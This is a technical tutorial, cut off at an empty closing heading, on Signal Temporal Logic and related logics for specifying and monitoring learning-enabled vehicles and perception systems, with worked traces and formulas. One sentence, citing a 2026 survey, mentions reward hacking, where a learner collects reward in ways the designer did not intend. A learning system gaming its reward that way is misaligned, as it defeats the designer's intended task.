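# Temporal logics for specifying requirements of learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

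## Learning-enabled systems, traces and the temporal logics used for them

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process together with the software that monitors or controls it. Examples include cars with automatic braking, drones, insulin pumps and power plants. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the behaviour of such a system as a mixture of physical quantities that change continuously and software states that change in jumps. The system is learning-enabled if at least one of its components, such as a neural network, was trained on data. That component may perform perception (finding pedestrians in a camera image), prediction (estimating where a pedestrian will be in two seconds) or control (computing a steering command from position and speed).

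Engineers need a precise way to state what a learning-enabled system must do, for example "never come within one metre of the obstacle, and reach the goal within seven seconds". Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about how things change over time. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which grew out of older logics for computer programs, is popular for systems whose quantities are real numbers.

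### Why requirements concern the closed loop

A controller and the machine it steers form a closed loop, in which each acts on the other. Write x_t for the state of the machine at step t (its position and speed, say), π for the trained controller and F for the physics. Then

x_{t+1} = F(x_t, π(x_t)).

The network's weights are part of π, but the distance to the obstacle is a function of x and cannot be determined from π alone. Putting the same network into a vehicle with worn brakes changes F, so a command that used to stop the vehicle well short of the obstacle may now stop it too late. Conversely, two networks with entirely different weights can drive a vehicle along the same path, and someone who cares about collisions has no reason to distinguish them. The need to consider the whole system is even clearer with a trained perception component, where whether a 30-centimetre error in the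 estimated position matters depends on where the vehicle is and how soon the next image corrects it.

Even if the physics never changed, a network's weights would be a poor place to state requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists three problems with deep networks as robot controllers: people cannot easily interpret them, they perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and small adversarial changes to the input can cause them to make errors. The survey also criticises the two usual ways to convey a task to a learner. Reward functions can lead to reward hacking, where the learner collects reward in a way the designer did not intend, and demonstrations can lead to overfitting. Neither makes it easy to define a task whose parts must happen in a certain order. A formula about behaviour makes this easy, and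 it stays the same when someone retrains or replaces the network.

Stating the requirement on behaviour also makes it possible to check a system whose internals nobody can inspect. Ničković (2008), in *Checking Timed and Hybrid Properties*, makes this case for monitoring, which checks recorded behaviours one at a time against a formula and needs no model of the system. Ničković had electronic circuits in mind, where even a single transistor reaches the designer as a closed software library containing hundreds of equations. A trained network is similarly easy to run but hard to interpret. Monitoring can show only that the recorded behaviours satisfy the requirement. Proving a claim about all possible behaviours takes a model of F and access to π, so the proof uses the network's weights even though the requirement doesn't mention them.

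### Traces and requirements

A trace, or signal, is the record of a system's quantities over time. Ničković defines it as a function w: T → V from a time domain T to the set V of possible states. T may be the non-negative real numbers, so that the trace has a value at every instant, or a list of sampling times. A trace is partial if it has values only up to some moment, as every recorded trace does.

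A requirement φ divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The acceptable traces form a set L(φ), and a trace w satisfies φ if w is in L(φ). This set is usually infinite, since there are infinitely many acceptable ways to drive to a goal, and a formula is a finite way to write it down. If L(S) is the set of all traces that a system S can produce, then S meets the requirement when L(S) ⊆ L(φ). Monitoring is much easier because it only checks whether one given trace w is in L(φ). Bartocci and colleagues think of the whole process as compression, because a behaviour may run for hours across dozens of variables and the engineer wants to reduce it to a few bits and numbers.

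Safety and reachability requirements are very common. Safety means that something bad never happens, for example that the vehicle never enters the unsafe zone. If the vehicle enters it even for an instant, nothing it does afterwards can repair the violation. Reachability means that something good happens, in practice by a deadline, for example that the vehicle enters the goal region within seven seconds. The vehicle only has to be in the region for an instant before the deadline to satisfy the requirement.

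The deadline does more than express impatience. Without one, no finite trace can ever refute a reachability requirement, because the vehicle might still arrive later. With one, the matter is settled after seven seconds at the latest. Logicians often define a safety property as one whose every violation already shows in some finite stretch of behaviour, and by that definition "reach the goal within seven seconds" is itself a safety property. The everyday distinction between avoiding and arriving is still worth keeping, since a parked vehicle avoids everything and arrives nowhere. (The word "reachability" also has a neighbouring use. Reachability analysis is a computation that works out which states a system can get into, and it is useful for checking both kinds of requirement.)

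Some requirements fall under neither of these headings. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once. The last two requirements are avoidance and arrival without a deadline. The first is a different kind, called recurrence, which no finite trace can confirm or refute. Recurrence makes sense for an idealised system that runs forever, but for a vehicle with a seven-second task, engineers nearly always put a time limit on every requirement.

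### From order, to time, to real values

Ničković describes a NAND gate, a circuit whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, at several levels of detail. These levels correspond rather well to the history of the logics. A digital designer sees a truth table, in which the inputs in each clock cycle determine the output. Someone concerned with timing sees an output that follows the inputs after a delay of 1 to 3 time units. Someone building the gate sees transistors and resistors, with voltages that vary continuously. The digital view requires a logic of ordered steps, the timing view also requires durations, and the voltages require real numbers.

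**Linear temporal logic (LTL).** This logic of ordered steps goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Most earlier work on program correctness dealt with programs that start, compute a result and stop. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so its correctness can't be defined by its final output. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds throughout an execution, such as two processes never being in their critical sections together. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows at some later point. For example, the system eventually grants every request. His framework already covered programs that drive robots, provided the system evolves in discrete steps.

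LTL as used today has the operators "always", "eventually", "until" and "next". They can express that a vehicle never enters the unsafe zone and eventually reaches the goal, or that it stays out of a junction until the light is green. LTL has no direct way to state how soon something must happen. Pnueli mentioned the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, but set it aside. An earlier proposal had used an explicit real-time clock, which he thought too powerful for the problems of concurrent programs that he wanted to solve.

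This omission is serious for a vehicle, because a controller that reaches the goal a year from now still satisfies "eventually". Bartocci and colleagues make the same complaint about clients, who need an answer within their lifetimes. In discrete time, a formula can work around the problem by counting steps with "next", so a response two or three steps from now is written "next next q, or next next next q". Such formulas quickly become clumsy. A seven-second deadline takes up to seven nested "next" operators at one sample per second and up to seven hundred at a hundred samples per second, so the formula has to change whenever the sampling rate does. The workaround isn't available in continuous time, because there is no next instant.

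**Metric temporal logic (MTL)**, which Ron Koymans published in 1990, adds a measure of distance between points in time and attaches durations to the temporal operators. "Eventually" becomes "eventually, between a and b time units from now", written ◇[a,b]. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives the typical example that any problem must be followed by a repair within five minutes. Untimed logics can state that the repair comes after the problem, but not how long after. For the vehicle, MTL allows the requirement "reach the goal" to become "reach the goal within seven seconds".

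**Metric interval temporal logic (MITL).** When time is continuous, no algorithm can decide for every MTL formula whether some behaviour satisfies it. The cause is punctual constraints, such as "every p is followed by a q exactly 5 time units later". A machine that checks this constraint has to store the time of every p in the last 5 units, and continuous time puts no limit on how many there can be. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger, 1996) showed that the problem becomes decidable in MITL, which bans intervals that consist of a single point. MITL cannot express "exactly 5", but it can express "more than 4.9 and less than 5.1", or any narrower window around 5.

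An algorithm can then answer the question, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Polynomial memory is enough when every interval either starts at zero or has no upper end, which covers plain deadlines. Alur and colleagues use the same methods to check automatically whether a real-time system satisfies an MITL formula, provided the system is given as a timed automaton, which is a finite-state machine with clocks.

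MITL can express nothing that MTL cannot, but it allows automatic reasoning. Its ban on exact timing constraints limits specifications of physical systems very little, since no sensor or clock can place an event at an exact instant. The ban also matters much less when checking a single recorded trace, because the trace has finitely many events and "exactly 5" is no harder to check than "about 5".

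**Signal Temporal Logic (STL).** All of these logics use propositions that are either true or false at each moment, such as "request" or "repair", but a vehicle's position or a voltage takes real values. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 to check simulation traces of continuous systems. STL adds numerical predicates to a bounded part of MITL. A predicate such as x > 0 turns a real-valued signal into a true-or-false one. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a later overview by Maler and Ničković, gives an example with two requirements. The absolute value of a signal x must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger switches on, |x| must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. LTL can already express "whenever" and "then", but the time limits of 600 and 300 need a timed logic, and the thresholds of 6 and 1 need STL's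 predicates.

This last step is small on paper. Bartocci and colleagues call STL a straightforward extension of LTL to continuous time and numerical predicates, and they concede that other logics could in principle do the same job. They attribute its popularity, in fields from analogue circuits to robotics and biochemistry, to how smoothly it combines the two. In MITL, an engineer could already define a proposition "close to the obstacle" outside the logic, but the formula would then contain only the verdict "close" or "not close", not the distance itself. An STL formula contains both the distance and the threshold, so one can calculate by how much a trace satisfies it. This number is called robustness, and it is a large part of why people who train and test learned controllers took up STL.

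### A vehicle with a learned controller

A small example will serve throughout. A vehicle with a learned controller and a top speed of 2 m/s drives in the plane, with distances in metres. The goal region is the disc of radius 1 m around the point (0, 0). The unsafe zone is the disc of radius 1 m around an obstacle centred at (3.5, 0). A recorder takes one sample per second from t = 0 to t = 7 and stores two numbers each time:

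- the clearance h, which is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus 1 m;
- the goal margin g, which is 1 m minus the distance to the goal's centre.

For both h and g, positive values are good and negative values are bad. A positive h means that the vehicle is outside the unsafe zone, and a positive g means that it is inside the goal region. At the start, g is −6.0 because the vehicle is 7 m from the goal's centre and 6 m from its edge.

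| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace A: h (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Trace A: g (m) | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Trace B: h (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Trace B: g (m) | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 |

In trace A, the vehicle drives towards the goal and must pass the obstacle on the way. The smallest sampled margin is 0.4 m, at t = 3. By t = 5 it is inside the goal region, and it is still there when the recording ends.

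Trace B is identical through t = 5, but then the vehicle turns back. At t = 6 it has left the goal region and is approaching the obstacle, and at t = 7 it is 0.2 m inside the unsafe zone. A learned controller could plausibly do this, for example if every training episode ended on arrival, so that the training data didn't cover what to do next.

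## Predicates: what a formula can say about a system's state

Predicates are the smallest statements in an STL formula. Each one concerns a single instant, and the temporal operators combine its values over time. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler write a predicate as f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the list of quantities in the trace and f is any function that maps them to one real number. They call the quantities primary signals and the value y = f(x) over time a secondary signal. The predicate is true when y is positive or zero and false otherwise.

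For the vehicle, the primary signals are its coordinates p₁ and p₂, and the clearance and goal margin are secondary signals:

h = √((p₁ − 3.5)² + p₂²) − 1 and g = 1 − √(p₁² + p₂²).

"Outside the unsafe zone" becomes h ≥ 0, and "in the goal region" becomes g ≥ 0. The recorder stores only h and g, which is enough for these two predicates but not for every statement about position. At t = 3 in trace A, the vehicle is 1.4 m from the obstacle's centre and 2.8 m from the goal's centre. Two positions match these distances, roughly (2.59, 1.06) and (2.59, −1.06), so this recording is not enough to check a requirement to pass the obstacle on the left.

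### Signed distances and other functions

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines propositions using sets rather than functions. In its version of MTL, a proposition labels a set of states and is true when the current state is in that set. Its numerical value is the signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest point outside the set when the state is inside, and minus the distance to the set when the state is outside. This definition requires a metric, which is a measure of the distance between two states.

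With ordinary distance in the plane, h is exactly the signed distance for the set "outside the unsafe zone", and g is the signed distance for the goal region. The two approaches therefore agree on the running example, but only because its author chose f to be a distance. Compare two ways to write the same avoidance requirement, with d for the distance to the obstacle's centre:

| d (m) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
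| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d − 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| d² − 1 | −0.75 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.96 | 15.0 |

The predicates d − 1 ≥ 0 and d² − 1 ≥ 0 are true together and false together, so a yes-or-no check can't tell them apart. At d = 1.4 m, however, they give 0.4 and 0.96, and only the first is a distance. (The second is in square metres.)

This matters because people want to read the number as a safety margin. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a formula has a nonzero value ε on some signal, then it has the same truth value on every signal that stays strictly inside a tube of radius |ε| around that signal at all times. For the single predicate h ≥ 0 at t = 3, a displacement of less than 0.4 m in any direction therefore leaves the vehicle outside the unsafe zone.

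Donzé and Maler have a similar theorem, but it limits changes in the secondary signals, not in the state. At d = 1.4 m, the predicate d² − 1 ≥ 0 has a margin of 0.96, measured in units of d² rather than metres. Although 0.96 is greater than 0.5, a push of 0.5 m towards the obstacle takes d to 0.9 m, which is inside the unsafe zone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because d² changes by 1.15, more than the 0.96 allowed. Dividing the margin by the steepest slope of f along the way gives a margin in metres. For d² that slope is 2.8 at d = 1.4 and falls as the vehicle gets closer, so 0.96 guarantees at least 0.34 m, slightly less than the true margin of 0.4 m.

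A function that isn't a distance is often the natural way to state a requirement. Suppose the vehicle can brake at 2 m/s² and therefore needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v. The predicate h − v²/4 ≥ 0 means that the vehicle could still stop before the unsafe zone if it were heading straight for it. At the top speed of 2 m/s with a clearance of 0.4 m, the left-hand side is −0.6, although the vehicle is still outside the zone. Computing a signed distance for this set would require a metric that trades metres against metres per second, followed by a search for the nearest boundary point, whereas evaluating f takes one line of arithmetic. However, the engineer has to keep track of what its value represents, especially when a formula combines several predicates in different units.

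The two approaches also treat a robustness value of zero differently. Donzé and Maler count it as true by convention. For Fainekos and Pappas, it does not determine the truth value, because the distance to a set is the same whether or not the set includes its boundary.

### Comparing two instants

A predicate is pointwise, meaning f receives values from only one instant. Donzé and Maler list this as a drawback of STL because a formula cannot combine values from different times before predicates turn them into true or false.

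One possible requirement is that the clearance h never shrinks by more than 1 m within a second. Trace A violates it between t = 1 and t = 2, when h falls from 1.8 to 0.6. Predicates with fixed thresholds, such as h ≥ 1.8 and h ≥ 0.6, can describe this drop, but the general requirement would need a separate threshold for every possible starting value.

A shift operator fixes this by letting a predicate use a signal's value from exactly one second later. The requirement can then be written as h(t + 1) − h(t) + 1 ≥ 0, which is false at t = 1 because the left-hand side is 0.6 − 1.8 + 1 = −0.2. Donzé and Maler's software supports such shifts, though their theory omits them for simplicity. An engineer can get the same effect by adding a column of shifted values to the recording.

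A shift works only for a delay known in advance. A formula that compares the clearance when braking begins with the clearance when the vehicle stops, however long that takes, must store information at the first moment and use it at the second. In some logics, a freeze operator does this by storing the current time in a variable that later parts of the formula can refer to. Freeze operators are useful for checking perception.

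### True clearance and estimated clearance

The notation h ≥ 0 gives no hint of where h came from. In a learning-enabled system there are several possibilities, and the same formula means something different for each:

| Source of the value | What a true predicate establishes |
| --- | --- |
| True state, for example from a simulator | The vehicle is outside the unsafe zone |
| Sensor reading, for example a laser range | The vehicle is outside, provided the sensor's error is smaller than the margin |
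| Learned estimate from camera images | The perception module places the vehicle outside |
| Another network output, such as a class probability | The network produced this output |

Suppose that the 0.4 m at t = 3 in trace A is a network's estimate, written ĥ, and that the true clearance h is −0.1 m. The vehicle is then 0.1 m inside the unsafe zone, and h ≥ 0 is false. But ĥ ≥ 0 is true with a margin of 0.4 m, so the vehicle's log records the requirement as satisfied at every sample. The tube guarantee doesn't apply because it covers only deviations below 0.4 m, and the estimate is off by 0.5 m.

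One repair is to subtract an error bound e from the estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than e, then ĥ − e ≥ 0 implies h ≥ 0. With e = 0.5, ĥ − e is −0.1, so the stricter predicate correctly fails. With e = 0.3, ĥ − e is 0.1, and the predicate wrongly passes because the estimate is off by more than 0.3.

The safety argument now requires the controller to keep ĥ at or above e and the perception module to keep |ĥ − h| at or below e. In the example with e = 0.3, the controller met its requirement and the perception module did not, which helps in deciding what to retrain. The vehicle can check the controller's requirement while driving because it has ĥ. Checking the perception module's requirement takes the true h, which is available in a simulator or a carefully surveyed recording but usually not on the road. Even a bound that held on every test image may not hold on the next image.

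### Why "pedestrian" has no formula over pixels

A clearance can be written as a formula once the positions are known, but "the object ahead is a pedestrian" has no formula over the pixels of an image. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a formula for stop signs would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign at the level of pixels. Anyone who could write that formula could program a detector directly from it and would not need machine learning.

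STL's definition of a predicate allows f to be any real-valued function, including a trained classifier's score minus 0.5. However, nobody has an independent, correct f to compare the classifier with.

A formula can leave out pixels and state a requirement only on the behaviour of the closed-loop system, such as that the vehicle never comes within one metre of a pedestrian. A simulator can evaluate this requirement because it places the pedestrian in the scene and so has the true position. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work by Tuncali and by Dreossi that used STL this way to test vehicles with learned perception.

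This is the requirement people ultimately care about, but it leaves the perception module unchecked. A vehicle that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post may still steer around them, so the error will do no harm until the pedestrian steps into the road. The result also depends on the simulator's images being realistic enough to cause the same errors as real ones.

### Using a second network as the predicate

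Xie and colleagues propose to delegate the difficult predicate to another network. In their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, a property has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the results. For the stop sign, f is the driving network under examination and s is a separate "specification network" trained only to detect stop signs:

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← s(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

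In words, if s detects a stop sign in an image, then f must respond to the same image with a command to slow down. The property concerns one image at one instant and has no temporal operators. Once both networks are encoded in the formula as arithmetic constraints, existing verification software can search all inputs at once for a violation.

In their traffic-sign experiments, Xie and colleagues shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels and used only the first ten of 43 sign classes. Their property required the network being checked to output a given class whenever the specification network detected it. The software proved this for every traffic-sign network. On handwritten digits, it found a violation in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues suspect that the traffic-sign networks passed because the images had so little detail. The experiments show that the method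 works in principle, but because the networks had only a few dozen hidden neurons, the results are weak evidence that it would scale to a car's vision system.

A successful proof shows that the two networks agree in the way the property requires. If both miss a sign covered in snow, s outputs "no", so the "if" part is false and the property holds even though the sign was missed. Xie and colleagues recommend training s on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to make shared errors less likely. This is sensible, but the method does not prove s correct. A reported violation can also be the result of a mistake by s.

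They use the same trick to address another problem. A search over all possible images tends to find violations on meaningless noise. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, usually reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so they can restrict the property to images that it reproduces to within some error ε. This makes the counterexamples more relevant, but it relies on a second network to identify realistic images.

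The newer *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses example images instead of a yes-or-no detector. A pretrained network converts each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The predicate is true when the current embedding is within a threshold ε of the embeddings of some target images, so an engineer can specify a goal by supplying pictures of it. This closely resembles a signed distance, but the distance is between embeddings, so it has no physical unit, and two scenes that differ in a way that matters for safety may have similar embeddings.

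### Quantifying over objects and frames

Other logics describe the perception module's output, which is typically a list of the objects detected in each video frame, with a class, probability and bounding box for each. Ordinary STL is poorly suited to such lists because, as *PerceMon* (2021) explains, an engineer can create a signal for each property of a fixed number of objects, but not for arbitrarily many objects per frame.

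Some perception errors appear only when frames are compared. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although its sensors had detected her. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say that the vehicle could not predict her path because its perception system kept changing how it classified her. The usual image-classification metrics score each frame separately, so they do not measure these changes.

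Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*, introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this purpose. It adds variables for objects and a freeze operator for frames. A project summary that builds on their work, *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, gives this formula in the same style:

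□ x.∀id@x. ((C(x, id) = cyclist ∧ P(x, id) > 0.7) → □ y.((x ≤ y ∧ y ≤ x + 5) → (C(y, id) = cyclist ∧ P(y, id) > 0.6))).

Here □ means "in every frame from now on", "x." stores the current frame number in x, ∀id@x ranges over all objects in that frame, and C and P are the object's class and the probability of that class. The formula means that whenever the perception module classifies an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it must keep classifying that object as a cyclist with probability above 0.6 for the next five frames.

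Hekmatnejad and colleagues provide real data to try this on. They ran SqueezeDet, a neural object detector, on six frames from the KITTI driving dataset and assigned the object identifiers by hand. The rows below list the left and right edges, in pixels, of the bounding boxes for two of these identifiers.

| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object 2: class | cyclist | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist | pedestrian | cyclist |
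| Object 2: probability | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Object 2: edges | 479–690 | 493–699 | 511–724 | 493–705 | 551–658 | 506–695 |
| Object 3: edges | 522–632 | 877–972 | 911–1001 | 541–649 | absent | 552–669 |

The formula fails almost at once. Object 2 is classified as a cyclist with probability 0.75 in frame 0 but only 0.57 in frame 1. In frame 2 its class changes while its box stays in nearly the same place, so this looks like a real classification error.

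In frame 4, however, the box is half as wide and sits where object 3 was in frame 3 and is again in frame 5. Most likely the detector missed the cyclist in that frame, and the pedestrian received the wrong identifier. The formula still counts this as a change of class. Its verdicts depend on accurate tracking, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects and that each object has a unique identifier.

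Their own logic, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), adds reasoning about regions to TQTL, and can catch some of these tracking errors. One of its formulas is

□ ∀id. ∃ □ˢ[0,3] σ(id),

where σ(id) is the region inside the object's bounding box. The operator □ˢ[0,3] produces a region rather than a truth value, namely the part of the image that the box covers in all frames from 0 to 3 ahead. The symbol ∃ requires that region to be non-empty. The formula thus means that no object may jump so far that its boxes in four consecutive frames have no point in common.

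The car in the same recording passes when checked from frame 0, since its boxes overlap heavily in the first four frames. Object 3 fails because its box jumps from pixels 522 to 632 in frame 0 to pixels 877 to 972 in frame 1, farther than a pedestrian can move in a twenty-fifth of a second. The identifier has moved to a second pedestrian further to the right. Finding this error requires no human labels. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), also found TQTL informative without labels when they applied it to SqueezeDet and YOLO, another detector. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran STPL on the human labels of public driving datasets and found inconsistencies in them.

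Because STPL is so expressive, checking an arbitrary formula on a recording is PSPACE-hard, and in practice the time can grow very rapidly with the size of the formula. A formula can be checked in polynomial time if it never uses a stored time or object inside the scope of a later freeze operator.

The more serious limitation is that a detector's output can be consistent but wrong. A detector that labels a pedestrian "cyclist" in every frame, with high probability and a smoothly moving box, satisfies both formulas above. So does one that never detects the pedestrian, because "for every object" covers only detected objects. Ruling out these errors requires ground truth. STPL's input can include the true labels alongside the perception output, so an engineer can specify how far and how often the two may differ.

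*Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) works at a more abstract level, using a first-order temporal logic of the past whose predicates stand for events. "First-order" means that variables can range over things such as object identifiers, as in TQTL. Because the operators refer to the past, a monitor can evaluate a formula at each moment from what has already happened. For example, a requirement might be that whenever the vehicle brakes for an object, it has detected that object at some earlier time. Such a formula can connect perception, planning and control without mentioning pixels or network weights. However, it doesn't check whether the reported events are correct, so the requirement is satisfied even if the vehicle brakes because the perception module reported a pedestrian who isn't there.

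## Always, eventually and until: syntax and truth on a trace

An STL formula is either a predicate or a combination of smaller formulas. Donzé and Maler need only four forms, which amount to this grammar:

φ ::= f(x) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

The symbol ::= means "is one of the following", and vertical bars separate the options. φ₁ and φ₂ can be any formulas, including ones with temporal operators, so these four forms are enough to build complicated requirements.

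Whether a formula is true depends on the trace and on the time t at which one evaluates it. With t + [a,b] for the set of instants from t + a to t + b, the rules are:

| Formula | In words | True at time t when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is at least zero now | the value of f(x) at t is at least 0 |
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at t |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ and φ₂ are both true at t |
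| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | φ₁ until φ₂, which comes between a and b time units from now | for some t′ in t + [a,b], φ₂ is true at t′ and φ₁ is true at every instant in [t, t′] |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at t = 0. The same rules work for continuous time and for lists of samples, except that with samples "every instant" means every sample. *GradSTL* (2025), a differentiable implementation of STL, uses this sampled version and includes the samples at both ends of the interval. We assume for now that the trace is long enough to contain every instant a rule refers to.

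### Or, implies, eventually and always

The other operators are abbreviations. "Or", written φ₁ ∨ φ₂, stands for ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂), and "implies", written φ₁ → φ₂, stands for ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂. Bartocci and colleagues start from "or" and derive "and", which doesn't change what the logic can express. The constant "true" stands for any formula of the form φ ∨ ¬φ.

"Eventually" is an until with nothing to maintain:

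◇[a,b]φ = true U[a,b] φ.

Since "true" holds at every instant, half of the until rule is trivial. What remains is that φ is true at some t′ in t + [a,b]. "Always" then means that φ does not eventually fail:

□[a,b]φ = ¬◇[a,b]¬φ.

In other words, φ is true at every t′ in t + [a,b]. So ◇ means "at some time in the interval" and □ means "at every time in the interval", and negation swaps them as it does ordinary quantifiers. A counterexample to □φ is therefore a time in the interval when φ is false. Trace B, for example, violates □[0,7](h ≥ 0) and so satisfies ◇[0,7](h < 0), because h is −0.2 at t = 7.

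Here are the two basic predicates on trace A, with T for true and F for false:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| h ≥ 0 | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| g (m) | −6.0 | −4.5 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| g ≥ 0 | F | F | F | F | F | T | T | T |

- □[0,7](h ≥ 0) is true because all eight samples of h ≥ 0 are true.
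- ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) is true because g ≥ 0 is true at t = 5. The samples at 6 and 7 are not needed.
- ◇[0,4](g ≥ 0) is false because g ≥ 0 is false at all five samples from 0 to 4. The vehicle is still half a metre short at the deadline.

The last formula is false at t = 0 but true at t = 1, where its window runs from 1 to 5. A formula, like a predicate, therefore has a truth value at each instant of a trace.

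"Eventually" does not distribute over "and". Trace B satisfies both ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0) and ◇[0,7](h < 0), since the vehicle is in the goal region at t = 5 and in the unsafe zone at t = 7. It does not satisfy ◇[0,7](g ≥ 0 ∧ h < 0), which requires both to hold at the same instant. "Always" does distribute over "and", so □(φ ∧ ψ) means the same as □φ ∧ □ψ.

The until formula (h ≥ 0) U[0,7] (g ≥ 0) means that the vehicle reaches the goal region within seven seconds and stays out of the unsafe zone up to that moment. Trace A satisfies it with t′ = 5. Trace B also satisfies it, because the vehicle enters the unsafe zone only after t′, and the formula does not constrain h after t′.

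### Computing truth from the leaves up

To evaluate a formula with nested operators, Maler and Ničković compute a satisfaction signal for every subformula, listing its truth values over time. They start with the predicates and work up to the whole formula, using each finished signal as input for the next. This avoids nested searches through the trace.

Suppose that whenever the clearance is below 0.7 m, it must be at least 1.5 m again within two seconds. As a formula, with the outer window limited to five seconds so that the recording is long enough, this is

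□[0,5](h < 0.7 → ◇[0,2](h ≥ 1.5)).

The formula's parse tree has □[0,5] at the root and the implication below it. One branch of the implication ends in the leaf h < 0.7. The other leads through ◇[0,2] to the leaf h ≥ 1.5. On trace A, the computation fills in this table from top to bottom:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h < 0.7 | F | F | T | T | F | F | F | F |
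| h ≥ 1.5 | T | T | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| ◇[0,2](h ≥ 1.5) | T | T | F | T | T | T | – | – |
| h < 0.7 → ◇[0,2](h ≥ 1.5) | T | T | F | T | T | T | – | – |
| whole formula | F | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Dashes in the table mark values that don't affect the verdict at t = 0. The trace violates the requirement because the clearance is 0.6 m at t = 2 and has recovered only to 1.2 m by t = 4. The closest approach, at t = 3, is not a violation, because the clearance reaches 2.0 m two seconds later. Allowing three seconds for the recovery would make the formula true.

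Rows for future operators are convenient to fill in from right to left. An until without a time limit is true at a sample if φ is true there and either ψ is also true there or the until is true at the next sample. One pass through the trace is therefore enough. Bartocci and colleagues also give algorithms for the timed operators, with total computation that grows linearly with the number of samples.

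In continuous time a row can't list every instant, so Maler and Ničković store the intervals on which a subformula is true. "Eventually" shifts these intervals backwards and stretches them. If g ≥ 0 is true from t = 5 to t = 7, then ◇[1,2](g ≥ 0) is true from t = 3, which is two seconds before the start, to t = 6, which is one second before the end. They also show how to break a timed until into simpler operators. With the until rule above, their identity becomes

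φ U[a,b] ψ = ◇[a,b]ψ ∧ □[0,a](φ U ψ),

where the U on the right has no time limit. A monitor thus needs no separate algorithm for timed until.

### Reach and stay, or keep coming back

The order of nested operators matters, like the order of quantifiers. Compare

◇[0,5]□[0,2](g ≥ 0) and □[0,5]◇[0,2](g ≥ 0).

The left formula ("reach and stay") means that at some instant in the first five seconds, the vehicle is in the goal region and stays there for the next two seconds. The right formula ("keep coming back") means that at every instant in the first five seconds, the vehicle is in the goal region or will be within two seconds.

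Trace A satisfies "reach and stay" because g is positive at t = 5, 6 and 7. It violates "keep coming back" because the vehicle is outside the goal region at t = 0, 1 and 2. In another trace, C, the vehicle starts half a metre outside the goal region and weaves across its edge, so g alternates between −0.5 and 0.5 at successive samples. Every two-second window contains a positive sample, so C satisfies "keep coming back", but it violates "reach and stay" because no three consecutive samples are positive.

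Trace A may surprise readers who know LTL. On infinite traces without time limits, ◇□φ implies □◇φ, because if a vehicle eventually stays in the goal region forever, then at every moment it will be there at some later time. With time limits, neither formula implies the other.

### Where a nested interval starts

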